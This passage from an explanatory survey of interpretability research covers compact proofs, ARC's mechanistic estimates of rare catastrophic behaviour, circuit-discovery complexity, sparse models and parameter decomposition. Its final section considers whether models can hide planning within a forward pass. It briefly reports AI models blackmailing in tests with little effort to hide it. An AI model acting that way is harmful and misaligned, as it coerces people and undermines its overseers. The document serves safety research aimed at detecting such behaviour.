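| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
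| The same, but bound related parts separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 34-million-step proof relies on a theorem about networks of this design. If the network is right on certain simpler lists, made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, then it is also right on the full list. This saves far more computation on longer lists. With ten numbers instead of four, testing every list would take more than a billion billion runs, while checking the simpler lists would take only about six times as much computation as with four.

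The shortest proofs also use the fact that a number's attention weight depends almost entirely on its size. This lets the team treat many lists as one case, provided they assume the worst list in each group. The proofs in the last two rows of the table differ only in how they handle a number in the list that two parts of the calculation depend on. Bounding each part separately allows that number to have a different value in each part, which is impossible. Moving most of what depends on the shared number into one part before bounding either part doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

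*Compact Proofs* gives a way to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for explanations produced by any method, since more precise explanations give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs. The experiments support the link between faithful explanations and tight bounds. Among proofs that describe the attention pattern using only the size of the numbers, the bound was higher for networks that fit this description better. In the clearest case, the fit explained 41 per cent of the variation in the bound.

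### Small errors without a pattern

A proof is much more demanding than the ablations in circuit studies. When Gross and colleagues switched off the part of the attention pattern that depends on a number's place in the list, average accuracy moved from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. Researchers doing an ordinary circuit study would call that part irrelevant and leave it out, but in a proof they have to assume that every part they leave out takes the values that would lower accuracy most.

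Worst-case errors add up quickly. If 10,000 independent errors of 0.01 each raise or lower a score at random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1. If they all go in the same direction, the total is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it can rule out that case.

The network computes its attention pattern by multiplying several matrices, which are tables of weights. The result is almost entirely a single pattern that depends on number size and is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. But multiplying out the matrices to confirm this takes a lot of computation. The team tried to reduce it by simplifying each matrix first and then bounding the combined error. The bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They call such errors structureless, and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they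 don't build up.

All 151 copies of this network use the same method, which can be described in two sentences, so the network is not a bag of heuristics. Yet the short proofs guarantee at most about 70 per cent accuracy for a network that is almost always right. The guarantee falls about 30 points short because the weights carry out the algorithm slightly imperfectly. This is a toy network, and real language models have many layers through which such errors can spread. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with claims about what typically happens, which would let a proof assume that errors with no apparent connection cancel.

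### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the compact-proofs project, works on that weaker kind of claim. Its researchers want to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the event is too rare to appear in any test. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), they hope to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to improve an estimate of the model's behaviour, and then train the model until the estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low.

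A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of a network's performance deduced from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. Winer admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition but gives a rule of thumb that an estimate should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, low error on 100 random inputs is no reason to expect low error in general. The rule applies to each part of a network as well as to the whole. An estimate can meet this standard and still be poor. For example, someone could estimate that a network choosing among ten options is 10 per cent accurate without looking at its weights.

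Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, comes with two ways of judging such estimates. One is the mean squared error for a given amount of computation, with random sampling as the competitor. If a network's accuracy is *p*, then testing it on *N* random inputs gives a mean squared error of

p(1 − p) / N

Sampling, which means estimating accuracy by running the network on test inputs, is hard to beat on a small network. If the network's accuracy is 95.3 per cent, 10,000 test inputs typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. *AlgZoo* adds the condition that the estimator receives suitable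 advice about the network.

The other measure, surprise accounting, defines full understanding. It counts how much coincidence an explanation leaves standing, in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. A check that would succeed by luck once in 2,048 tries costs 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise within the explanation + surprise that remains once the explanation is given

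The next step is to compare the total with the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. If training in effect picked one network out of 2⁴⁰, we should expect about 40 bits of coincidence from that selection. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total surprise is no higher than this. Any excess means that something has been attributed to chance when it must have a reason.

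### A network with ten parameters

ARC's smallest worked example receives two numbers, *x₀* and then *x₁*, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which here is simply the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, so it takes in one number at a time and updates its neurons after each. It has two neurons, *u* and *v*, which both start at zero. After a rescaling that leaves its behaviour unchanged, each new input *x* updates both neurons at once:

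u ← max(0, x − a·u + b·v)
v ← max(0, −x + c·u − d·v)

In the trained network, *a* and *d* are between 0 and 1, while *b* and *c* are at least 1. The answer depends on the sign of

D = S·v − P·u

where *S* and *P* are positive. If D is negative, the network answers that the first number is the smaller.

Suppose *x₀* is positive. The first update gives *u* = *x₀* and *v* = 0, and the second gives *u* = max(0, *x₁* − *a x₀*) and *v* = max(0, *c x₀* − *x₁*). There are then three cases:

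- If *x₁* is below *a x₀*, only *v* is active and D = S(*c x₀* − *x₁*). This is positive, which is right because *x₁* is smaller.
- If *x₁* is above *c x₀*, only *u* is active and D = −P(*x₁* − *a x₀*). This is negative, which is right because *x₀* is smaller.
- If *x₁* is in between, both are active and D = (aP + cS)*x₀* − (P + S)*x₁*.

A negative *x₀* gives three more cases of the same kind, with *b* replacing *c* and *d* replacing *a*. In the (*x₀*, *x₁*) plane, the six cases are wedges that meet at the origin, and D is a simple linear formula within each.

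All the errors occur in the two wedges where both neurons are active. There the network would be perfect if the coefficients of *x₀* and *x₁* were equal, and in the trained network they agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The line where D changes sign is therefore tilted slightly away from the line *x₀* = *x₁*, by about 1/4,096 of a radian. Inputs that fall between the two lines get the wrong answer. There is one such sliver in each of the two wedges, and the test inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin, so the error rate is

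2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This estimate closely matches the error rate ARC measured by running the network. It took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to come as close.

The surprise within the explanation comes from three sets of checks:

- ARC checked the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* is larger or smaller than 1 in size. These are 14 yes-or-no facts, or 14 bits.
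- In each of the four wedges with one active neuron, they checked which coefficient is larger, for 4 bits.
- In each of the other two wedges, they checked that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹, for 22 bits.

The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact. (The 4 bits could be saved. In the first case above, for example, the coefficients are *cS* and *S*, and *c* is known to be at least 1, so we already know which is larger.) ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits of optimization, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC therefore concludes that it fully understands the network, but this is partly a judgement because nobody measured those bits directly.

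The analysis also shows that when *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* all equal 1 and *P* equals *S*, D is a positive multiple of *x₀* − *x₁* everywhere, so the network is never wrong.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking the wedges one by one works because there are only six. Their number can grow exponentially with depth, and in a recurrent network each additional input adds depth. A case-by-case explanation of a deeper network would soon contain more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights. The bits of optimization cannot exceed the bits in the weights, so such an explanation could not count as full understanding, however accurate it was. It would also take more computation than sampling.

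The next network that ARC studied has four neurons and finds the second-largest of three numbers. It has 32 parameters and is 98.5 per cent accurate. Several of its regions are nearly mirror images of one another, so one check can cover several regions. The researchers used these approximate symmetries to roughly match the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure than with the first. They could again build a better one by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

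The third network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, takes in ten numbers, and is 95.3 per cent accurate. It has too many regions to check, even using symmetries, so the researchers looked for features instead. They found five neurons that take almost no input from the rest of the network. Two of them together track the largest number so far. The others compare the latest number with the largest of a group that leaves one number out.

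Suppose the inputs so far are 0.4, 1.5 and 0.9. One neuron holds the largest number minus the latest, which is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. Another holds the same difference but leaves out 1.5, the number before the latest, which gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The 0.6 means that the latest number is not the largest, and the 0 means that it would be the largest without 1.5, so 0.9 is the second-largest.

The researchers extended this idea to a hand-built network of 22 neurons that leaves out each of the ten inputs in turn and is 99 per cent accurate. But it is a different network from the trained one, and the analysis of the trained network stops here for three reasons. Most of its remaining 11 neurons have dense connections, so no small group of them can be studied alone. The researchers could not match most of the trained neurons with neurons in the hand-built network. And their descriptions of the five neurons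 are approximate, with larger errors for the more complex ones, and the analysis doesn't account for these errors. As a result, the researchers have established several facts about the trained network but cannot deduce its 95.3 per cent accuracy from them.

ARC asked other researchers for a method that estimates this accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC proposed adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered copies, so that a method couldn't succeed through a lucky guess.

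One reader of the announcement showed that the activity of four neurons closely follows a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest arrived. The formula captured 99.2 per cent of the variation in that activity, but it was fitted to observed activity, and the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce it. Another reader, Keane, found that switching off almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, so no small circuit accounts for most of the network's performance. He also found that the network encodes the answer in two ways, depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. When the eight smaller numbers were set to zero, the network made no mistakes, which suggests that interference from those numbers causes its usual errors.

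The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied by asking whether this analysis could be turned into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. No solution appears to have been published by early December 2026. In June, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described such estimates for trained networks as "challenging, even for tiny models".

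### Starting from random networks

ARC's strategy is to solve the problem for networks with random weights and then adapt the method to each step of training. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this to a proof by induction with random networks as the base case, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) largely solved the base case for wide, shallow networks. Its method carries a statistical summary of all possible inputs from layer to layer, instead of running inputs through the network. The simplest summary is each neuron's average activity. A better one adds how strongly each pair of neurons varies together, and further versions add groups of three or four. For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a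 factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With the computation needed to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. That many samples would almost never include such an event. ARC wants this kind of result for catastrophic behaviour, but these estimates were for random, untrained networks.

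Sampling has an advantage over formulas in deeper networks. ARC ran a public contest to improve the estimates, and its first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. An August 2026 account by jamesrahenry, an entrant, reports that the leading methods ran the networks on carefully chosen inputs. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value, but even that version would have placed only about fifth. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the second phase moved to networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, a shape better suited to formulas. Entries for that phase closed in October.

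Wu and colleagues propose separating a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part, which their formulas would handle. Finding the structured part will probably require a record of the training, and they leave this to future work. Neyman and colleagues reported some progress on trained two-layer networks.

ARC had hoped to prove that some mechanistic estimate always does strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N, so its sum over all N grows without limit. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimate could always make the corresponding sum finite, which requires errors that shrink slightly faster. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof language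 Lean. The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture about estimators that may look up only a limited number of values, and makes the main version very likely false.

The matching sampling principle is unaffected, since it only requires mechanistic estimates to do as well as sampling. But the stronger conjecture would have let researchers replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a precise test of whether an estimate beats sampling by this margin. Hilton and colleagues now have less hope of finding a simple test like this. They also point out that some methods that choose their sample inputs evenly pass the proposed test without being mechanistic. Researchers must therefore still rely partly on judgement to decide whether an accurate estimate also explains a network.

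### How hard it is to find a circuit

The difficulties so far concern particular networks, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how hard it is for any algorithm to find circuits in an arbitrary network. In one of their problems, the algorithm is given a network, a single input and a number *k*. It must find at most *k* neurons that still produce the network's original output on that input when all the other neurons are switched off, or establish that no such set exists.

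They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every network, and none exists unless P = NP, which few experts believe. If the circuit must match the network on all inputs, the problem belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder still, because even checking a candidate is difficult. This may explain why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail elsewhere. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't make the problem tractable under any of the five definitions of approximation they tried. Similar results hold for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set whose activity determines the output when copied in from another input.

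A small serial depth does not by itself make a network's circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem stays hard, in a technical sense, even when the number of layers, the number of inputs and outputs, the size of the weights and the size of the circuit are all small. Their proof does not limit the width of the layers, so the result applies to networks that are shallow and very wide.

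Some weaker requests are easy to meet, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the output on a given input, along with one neuron that circuit cannot do without. Starting with the whole network, a researcher can switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit left just before that change needs the last neuron switched off, but it may also contain any number of useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automatic method finds circuits of this kind, which would explain why it gives useful results without finding the smallest circuit. Finding the neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another is also easy.

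These worst-case results show that no efficient algorithm works on every network, including ones designed to be difficult, but not that trained networks are among the difficult ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the problem easier, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that practical programs often solve large NP-complete problems, and that researchers could translate the single-input version into a form those programs accept.

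The theorems also assume that the algorithm receives only the finished network. ARC plans to follow a network through training, which would give the algorithm more information, and the theorems don't show that the problem is still hard in that case. But if the problem is as hard for trained networks as it is in the worst case, AI systems doing the research would face the same limit as people.

Finding the smallest circuit also differs from understanding a network. Nikankin and colleagues learned a good deal about arithmetic from a circuit that nobody has shown to be minimal. ARC's 432-parameter network has only 16 neurons, so a computer could find its smallest accurate circuit by testing all 65,536 subsets of them. But almost every ablation does so much damage that this circuit is probably close to the whole network, and finding it would explain very little.

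### When many rules need a long explanation

Full reverse engineering faces obstacles besides wide collections of heuristics. The network that finds the largest of four numbers follows one simple algorithm, and ARC's 432-parameter network has not been shown to be a bag of heuristics. The obstacles in these cases were untidy weights, dense connections and approximation errors that nobody could track. A large model would presumably have these problems even if it used a compact algorithm for every task. This separately supports the pessimistic argument's conclusion, but only as a claim about present methods, because none of these failures proves that no short explanation exists.

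An explanation can be manageable even when a network has many rules. Suppose a network has 40 rules, each of which adds a fixed amount to a score when active. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations of active rules, but the average score depends only on how often each rule is active and how much it adds, which is 80 numbers in total. This is true even if the rules tend to be active together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. How much the score varies also depends on how often each of the 780 pairs of rules is active together, and the chance of an extreme score may depend on larger groups as well.

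The effort needed for a complete explanation therefore depends on how the rules interact and on what the explanation is for. Rules are easy to summarize when their outputs are only added together. When the output of one rule decides whether another fires, as happens from layer to layer, the number of cases can multiply with depth. Safety researchers are often more interested in the probability of a rare failure than in average accuracy, but that probability is usually harder to deduce because the failure may depend on an unusual combination of rules.

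Shared structure can shorten a long list, as it did for the legal-move patterns in OthelloGPT and the regions of the 32-parameter network. This helps less the more the copies differ in ways that affect the output. The symmetries in ARC's network are only approximate, and each deviation either lengthens the description or, if left out, introduces an error.

Surprise accounting allows for the possibility that no shared structure exists. If training selected 1,000 unrelated heuristics, with 20 bits of optimization each, an explanation with 20,000 bits of surprise could still count as full understanding. By this standard, a bag of heuristics can have a complete explanation, but the explanation will be about as large as what the network learned. For a language model, it could be far too long for any person to read, though a computer might still use it to calculate how the model will behave.

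Such a calculation would have to cover the interactions between rules as well as the rules themselves, because rules that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Winer therefore wants to break a model into pieces that are both simple and independent, so that they cannot combine to produce a bad outcome.

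## Experiments that try to make the rules fewer or easier to separate

Researchers trained nearly all the networks discussed so far with standard methods and described them in terms of standard components, such as neurons and attention heads. They found many rules that are hard to separate, which could be a result of the tasks, the training or the description. If the tasks are the cause, any network that does them well will need about as many rules. If the training or the description is the cause, researchers may be able to make the rules fewer or easier to separate.

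Several groups have tried to make a network's rules fewer or easier to separate. The best result would be a network that does the same job with fewer rules. A more modest result would be rules that researchers can study one at a time, even if there are just as many. These experiments also risk only renaming the rules, producing a tidier list that predicts the network's behaviour no better than before.

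### Two networks that draw the same skull

A tiny network that draws a skull is the clearest evidence that a task need not make a network untidy. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took it from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each image came from a small neural network that received a pixel's position and returned its colour. Visitors chose parents from 15 images at a time, and the software produced the next generation by varying the parents' weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. The site set no target, and left-right symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did.

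The researchers then gave a second network the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull using gradient descent, the standard training method. The two images look identical, but the networks are very different inside. Their only inputs are pixel positions, so a picture can show a neuron's output at every position. In the bred network these pictures are symmetric from the early layers on and only 24 are distinct, while in the trained network they are a patchwork with no symmetry before the output layer. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network it distorts the image in meaningless ways.

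Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the two halves of the skull separately, and entangled because changes that should affect one feature also disturb others. Neurons might be the wrong units for describing the trained network, so the team also changed many weights at once in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of units. The bred skull still varied sensibly while the trained one broke up, so the bred network does seem to do the same job with fewer rules. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley gave the breeding algorithm finished images as fixed targets and got much more bloated networks, which suggests that having no target matters more than the algorithm.

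How far this applies to language models is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues point to behaviour in GPT-3 that looks fractured. It could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials it gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its mechanisms for adding different things may have merged, or that separate mechanisms may now cover more cases. They also cite the Othello and arithmetic studies discussed earlier, which therefore add no independent support.

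Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, which is some evidence against the hypothesis that ordinary training tends to miss shared mechanisms. Language models are trained on a huge variety of texts that involve addition, which probably rewards sharing, whereas the skull network was trained on only one image. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether it learns symmetry, but they have not done so. Their result shows that training can produce a more tangled network than a task requires, but not how much of the tangling in a language model is avoidable. There is also no established way to train a language model by open-ended search.

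### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used gradient descent to train small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it hard for a model to spread one concept over many neurons.

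To measure the effect, the team wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it alone. Their search attaches an on-off switch to every neuron and channel, holds those switched off at their average activity, and adjusts the switches to keep errors and circuit size low. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a task's circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on that task.

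The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons or single channels) and 9 connections. Suppose a program opens a string with a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal forward, which makes a double mark the most likely next token. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

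Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting errors on new inputs is strong evidence for the explanation. Sparse training made the circuit readable, but the circuit is still a heuristic, because a procedure that counted brackets would not fail on long lists.

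Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits in detail, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes that also did other things. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply, which is close to what the pessimistic argument claims.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that it is still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

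Because sparse models take so much computation, the team also tried using them to explain existing models. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two before each attention or MLP block. Training rewards the pair for reproducing the ordinary model's output even when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. The team then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and sent the change across a bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that the sparse model's concepts correspond to something in the ordinary model, but the two could still compute them differently. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by building bridges only for narrow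 subjects such as deception.

### More room for the same rules

A sparse model's circuits are smaller, but the model as a whole doesn't necessarily contain fewer rules. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restricted neuron activity instead of weights. They trained a five-layer model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP on children's stories, and allowed only 8 of those neurons to be active at a time. To test whether the neurons were readable, they had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use the description to pick out new examples that activate it. The language model was right 86.6 per cent of the time for the sparse model's neurons, and 60.5 per cent for those of an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

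The ordinary model had 1,024 neurons per MLP, so the readable one needed eight times as many. The researchers also trained an ordinary MLP to imitate a sparse one and found that each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This supports the theory of superposition, because the functions of readable neurons became mixed when a network had to fit them into fewer neurons. It also suggests that sparsity separates rules mostly by spreading them over more neurons. If so, each part of a sparse large language model could be readable, but the model could have far too many parts for anyone to read them all.

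Many weights in sparse models also remain unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off single weights and asked an AI model to write a short rule for when each weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule said it should matter. A rule passed if this undid at least three quarters of the damage on new text, while restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than a quarter. In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

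### Choosing a name in a sentence

The circuit for quotation marks is much smaller than one of the best-known circuits in an ordinary language model. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple way to do this is to find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other. GPT-2 small uses 26 of its 144 attention heads for the task. Some detect that John is repeated, others steer attention away from John, and others copy Mary to the output. Several heads do the same job, a few make the correct answer less likely, and some take over only when researchers switch off the main ones.

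Comparing 26 heads with 12 nodes overstates the benefit of sparse training, because choosing the name is a harder task and a head is a much bigger unit than a node. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by further training existing models, including GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. They trained the models to use as few attention connections between tokens as possible while predicting text almost as well as before. GPT-2 then used 0.22 per cent of the possible connections and OLMo 0.44 per cent. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between parts.

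In this experiment the number of parts did fall, so the models had a lot of attention they could do without after ordinary training. But the extra training changed the models' weights, so the simpler circuits may be partly new mechanisms, and explaining them may not fully explain the original models. The method also puts no pressure on the MLPs to become simpler, and Nikankin and colleagues found most of the heuristics for arithmetic there.

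A small circuit can also be an artifact of the search that found it. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment on three language tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, and results on the third were mixed. One task was a simpler version of the name problem. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The prompts used in the search always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name.

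Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on these prompts. Many of those circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81 per cent of such prompts. The search had combined parts of the model into a shortcut that could not have been the model's own method. It even found a circuit of about 30 nodes for the nonsense task of continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one.

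The model doesn't use such circuits, so finding them doesn't make its rules fewer or easier to separate. Drori concludes that the search is flawed, but not necessarily that sparse training is. Drori set removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may produce larger but more faithful circuits. Still, a small circuit that performs well is weaker evidence than it appears unless it also predicts what the full model does on new kinds of input, as the bracket circuit did.

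### Splitting the weights of a finished network

Parameter decomposition tries to describe an existing network better by splitting its weights into parts that add up to the original network, chosen so that only a few parts matter for any one input. Sparse autoencoders instead describe the network's activity, rewriting it as a few active features from a long learned list. A new description isn't automatically simpler. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

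The first version, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced, was too expensive and too sensitive to its settings for anything beyond toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper and better at recovering mechanisms that researchers already knew were there. In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a complete small language model. Their version writes each weight matrix W as

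W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part responds to one direction of activity, v, and writes to one direction, u. Δ is whatever the parts leave out. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for rules in superposition. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, from 0 to 1. Researchers should be able to weaken or remove a part with importance 0 without changing the output. Training keeps five quantities low:

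- the change in output when random choices weaken the unimportant parts
- the change in output when an adversary chooses how to weaken them so as to do the most damage
- the total importance of the parts on each token
- an extra penalty for parts that are important on many tokens
- the size of Δ

The adversary helps rule out decompositions that only record the network's outputs. For example, a decomposition could have a separate part for every training text, which reproduces the network's output on that text and counts as unimportant everywhere else. With only the important part switched on, it would match the network perfectly, but it would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. It fails when the adversary can switch the supposedly unimportant parts back on in any combination, because they interfere with one another. One of the method's developers recommended random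 or adversarial ablation as a remedy for the false circuits that Drori found.

The extra penalty addresses a different problem, which appears in a theoretical toy network. This network fits 64 small circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight circuits share the same starting or target neurons, so the eight parts in a group add up to a single part of the same simple form. Without the penalty, nothing in training would favor separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs that some of their parts combined two unrelated computations.

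The researchers split a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and processing a token required 205 of them on average. Many parts have recognizable roles, and the researchers changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing one part by hand. Parts in the attention layers typically span several heads. A count such as the 26 heads in GPT-2 small may therefore partly reflect how a network spreads a rule over its heads, not only how many rules it has.

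The method separates rules but does not make the full description much shorter. Each part consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 10,000 parts contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they describe. The description is much shorter for an individual token, where the 205 important parts contain at most 3 per cent as many numbers as the matrices. This helps to explain one forward pass, but full reverse engineering would still require understanding all 10,000 parts and their interactions.

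The separation is also imperfect. With only the important parts switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. An adversary that takes 20 steps to choose which parts to ablate changes the output moderately, but one that takes 320 steps finds combinations of "unimportant" parts whose removal ruins the output. An adversary can exploit random noise even when a description is good, so Bushnaq and colleagues don't demand complete robustness. But they don't know how much robustness they need before explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the whole model. They have also barely begun to study how the parts interact at the neurons, where one part can change the effect of another.

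In a post announcing *Interpreting language model parameters*, the developers describe the approach as more or less ready for larger models. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post doubted that transformers are sparse enough for it, but would not be surprised if small ones had satisfying sparse explanations.

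## Whether shallow rules leave room for hidden planning

None of these methods yet gives researchers a complete list of a large model's rules, so nobody can rule out hidden planning by checking each one. According to the hopeful argument, researchers don't need a complete list if one forward pass is too short to contain a plan, because the architecture then excludes most hidden planning and safety training only has to deal with the small rules that remain.

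### The lookup-table picture

According to the lookup-table post, its author would have expected in 2019 that AI systems as capable as those of early 2026 would be almost uncontrollable and would pursue their goals ruthlessly. Language models mostly did not behave like that. The post explains this by comparing a model to a huge lookup table whose entries are small circuits instead of fixed answers. The circuits overlap in superposition, and each can use the output of others as its input.

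The post illustrates the depth limit with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, which keeps a list of 12,288 numbers at each position. Each entry in a matrix product is then a sum of about 12,288 terms, and adding them in pairs takes 13 to 14 steps, because 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A layer has four such products that must happen one after another, two in the attention heads and two in the MLP. Over 96 layers, they take 96 × 4 × 14 = 5,376 steps. The formula from Sheffield and colleagues also counts the smaller operations and the sums over the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can read:

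96 × (4 × 14 + 11 + 17) = 8,064

An ordinary processor gets through that many steps in a few millionths of a second, though it does far less at each step.

The author infers that a model must also choose its circuits quickly, using features of the prompt that it can detect in parallel. This fits the author's impression that models try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to work out a better one. Misbehaviour in tests, such as blackmail, also looks opportunistic to the author, with no larger plan behind it and little effort to hide it afterwards. These impressions are weak evidence, because people would be less likely to notice carefully planned misbehaviour.

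### How many circuits fit in a trillion parameters

If the circuits are independent, the post's guess of fewer than a quadrillion circuits in a trillion parameters sets the upper limit far too high. At 16 bits each, a trillion parameters hold 16 trillion bits, or 0.016 bits for each of a quadrillion circuits. A rule that raises the score of one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 needs 17 bits just to specify the token.

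Superposition does not remove this limit. In constructions like the one in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the number of parameters the network needs still grows roughly in proportion to the total number of parameters in the small circuits. If each circuit has 1,000 parameters, a trillion-parameter model has room for about a billion circuits. One commenter on the lookup-table post made the same objection, saying that space in the weights is the scarce resource.

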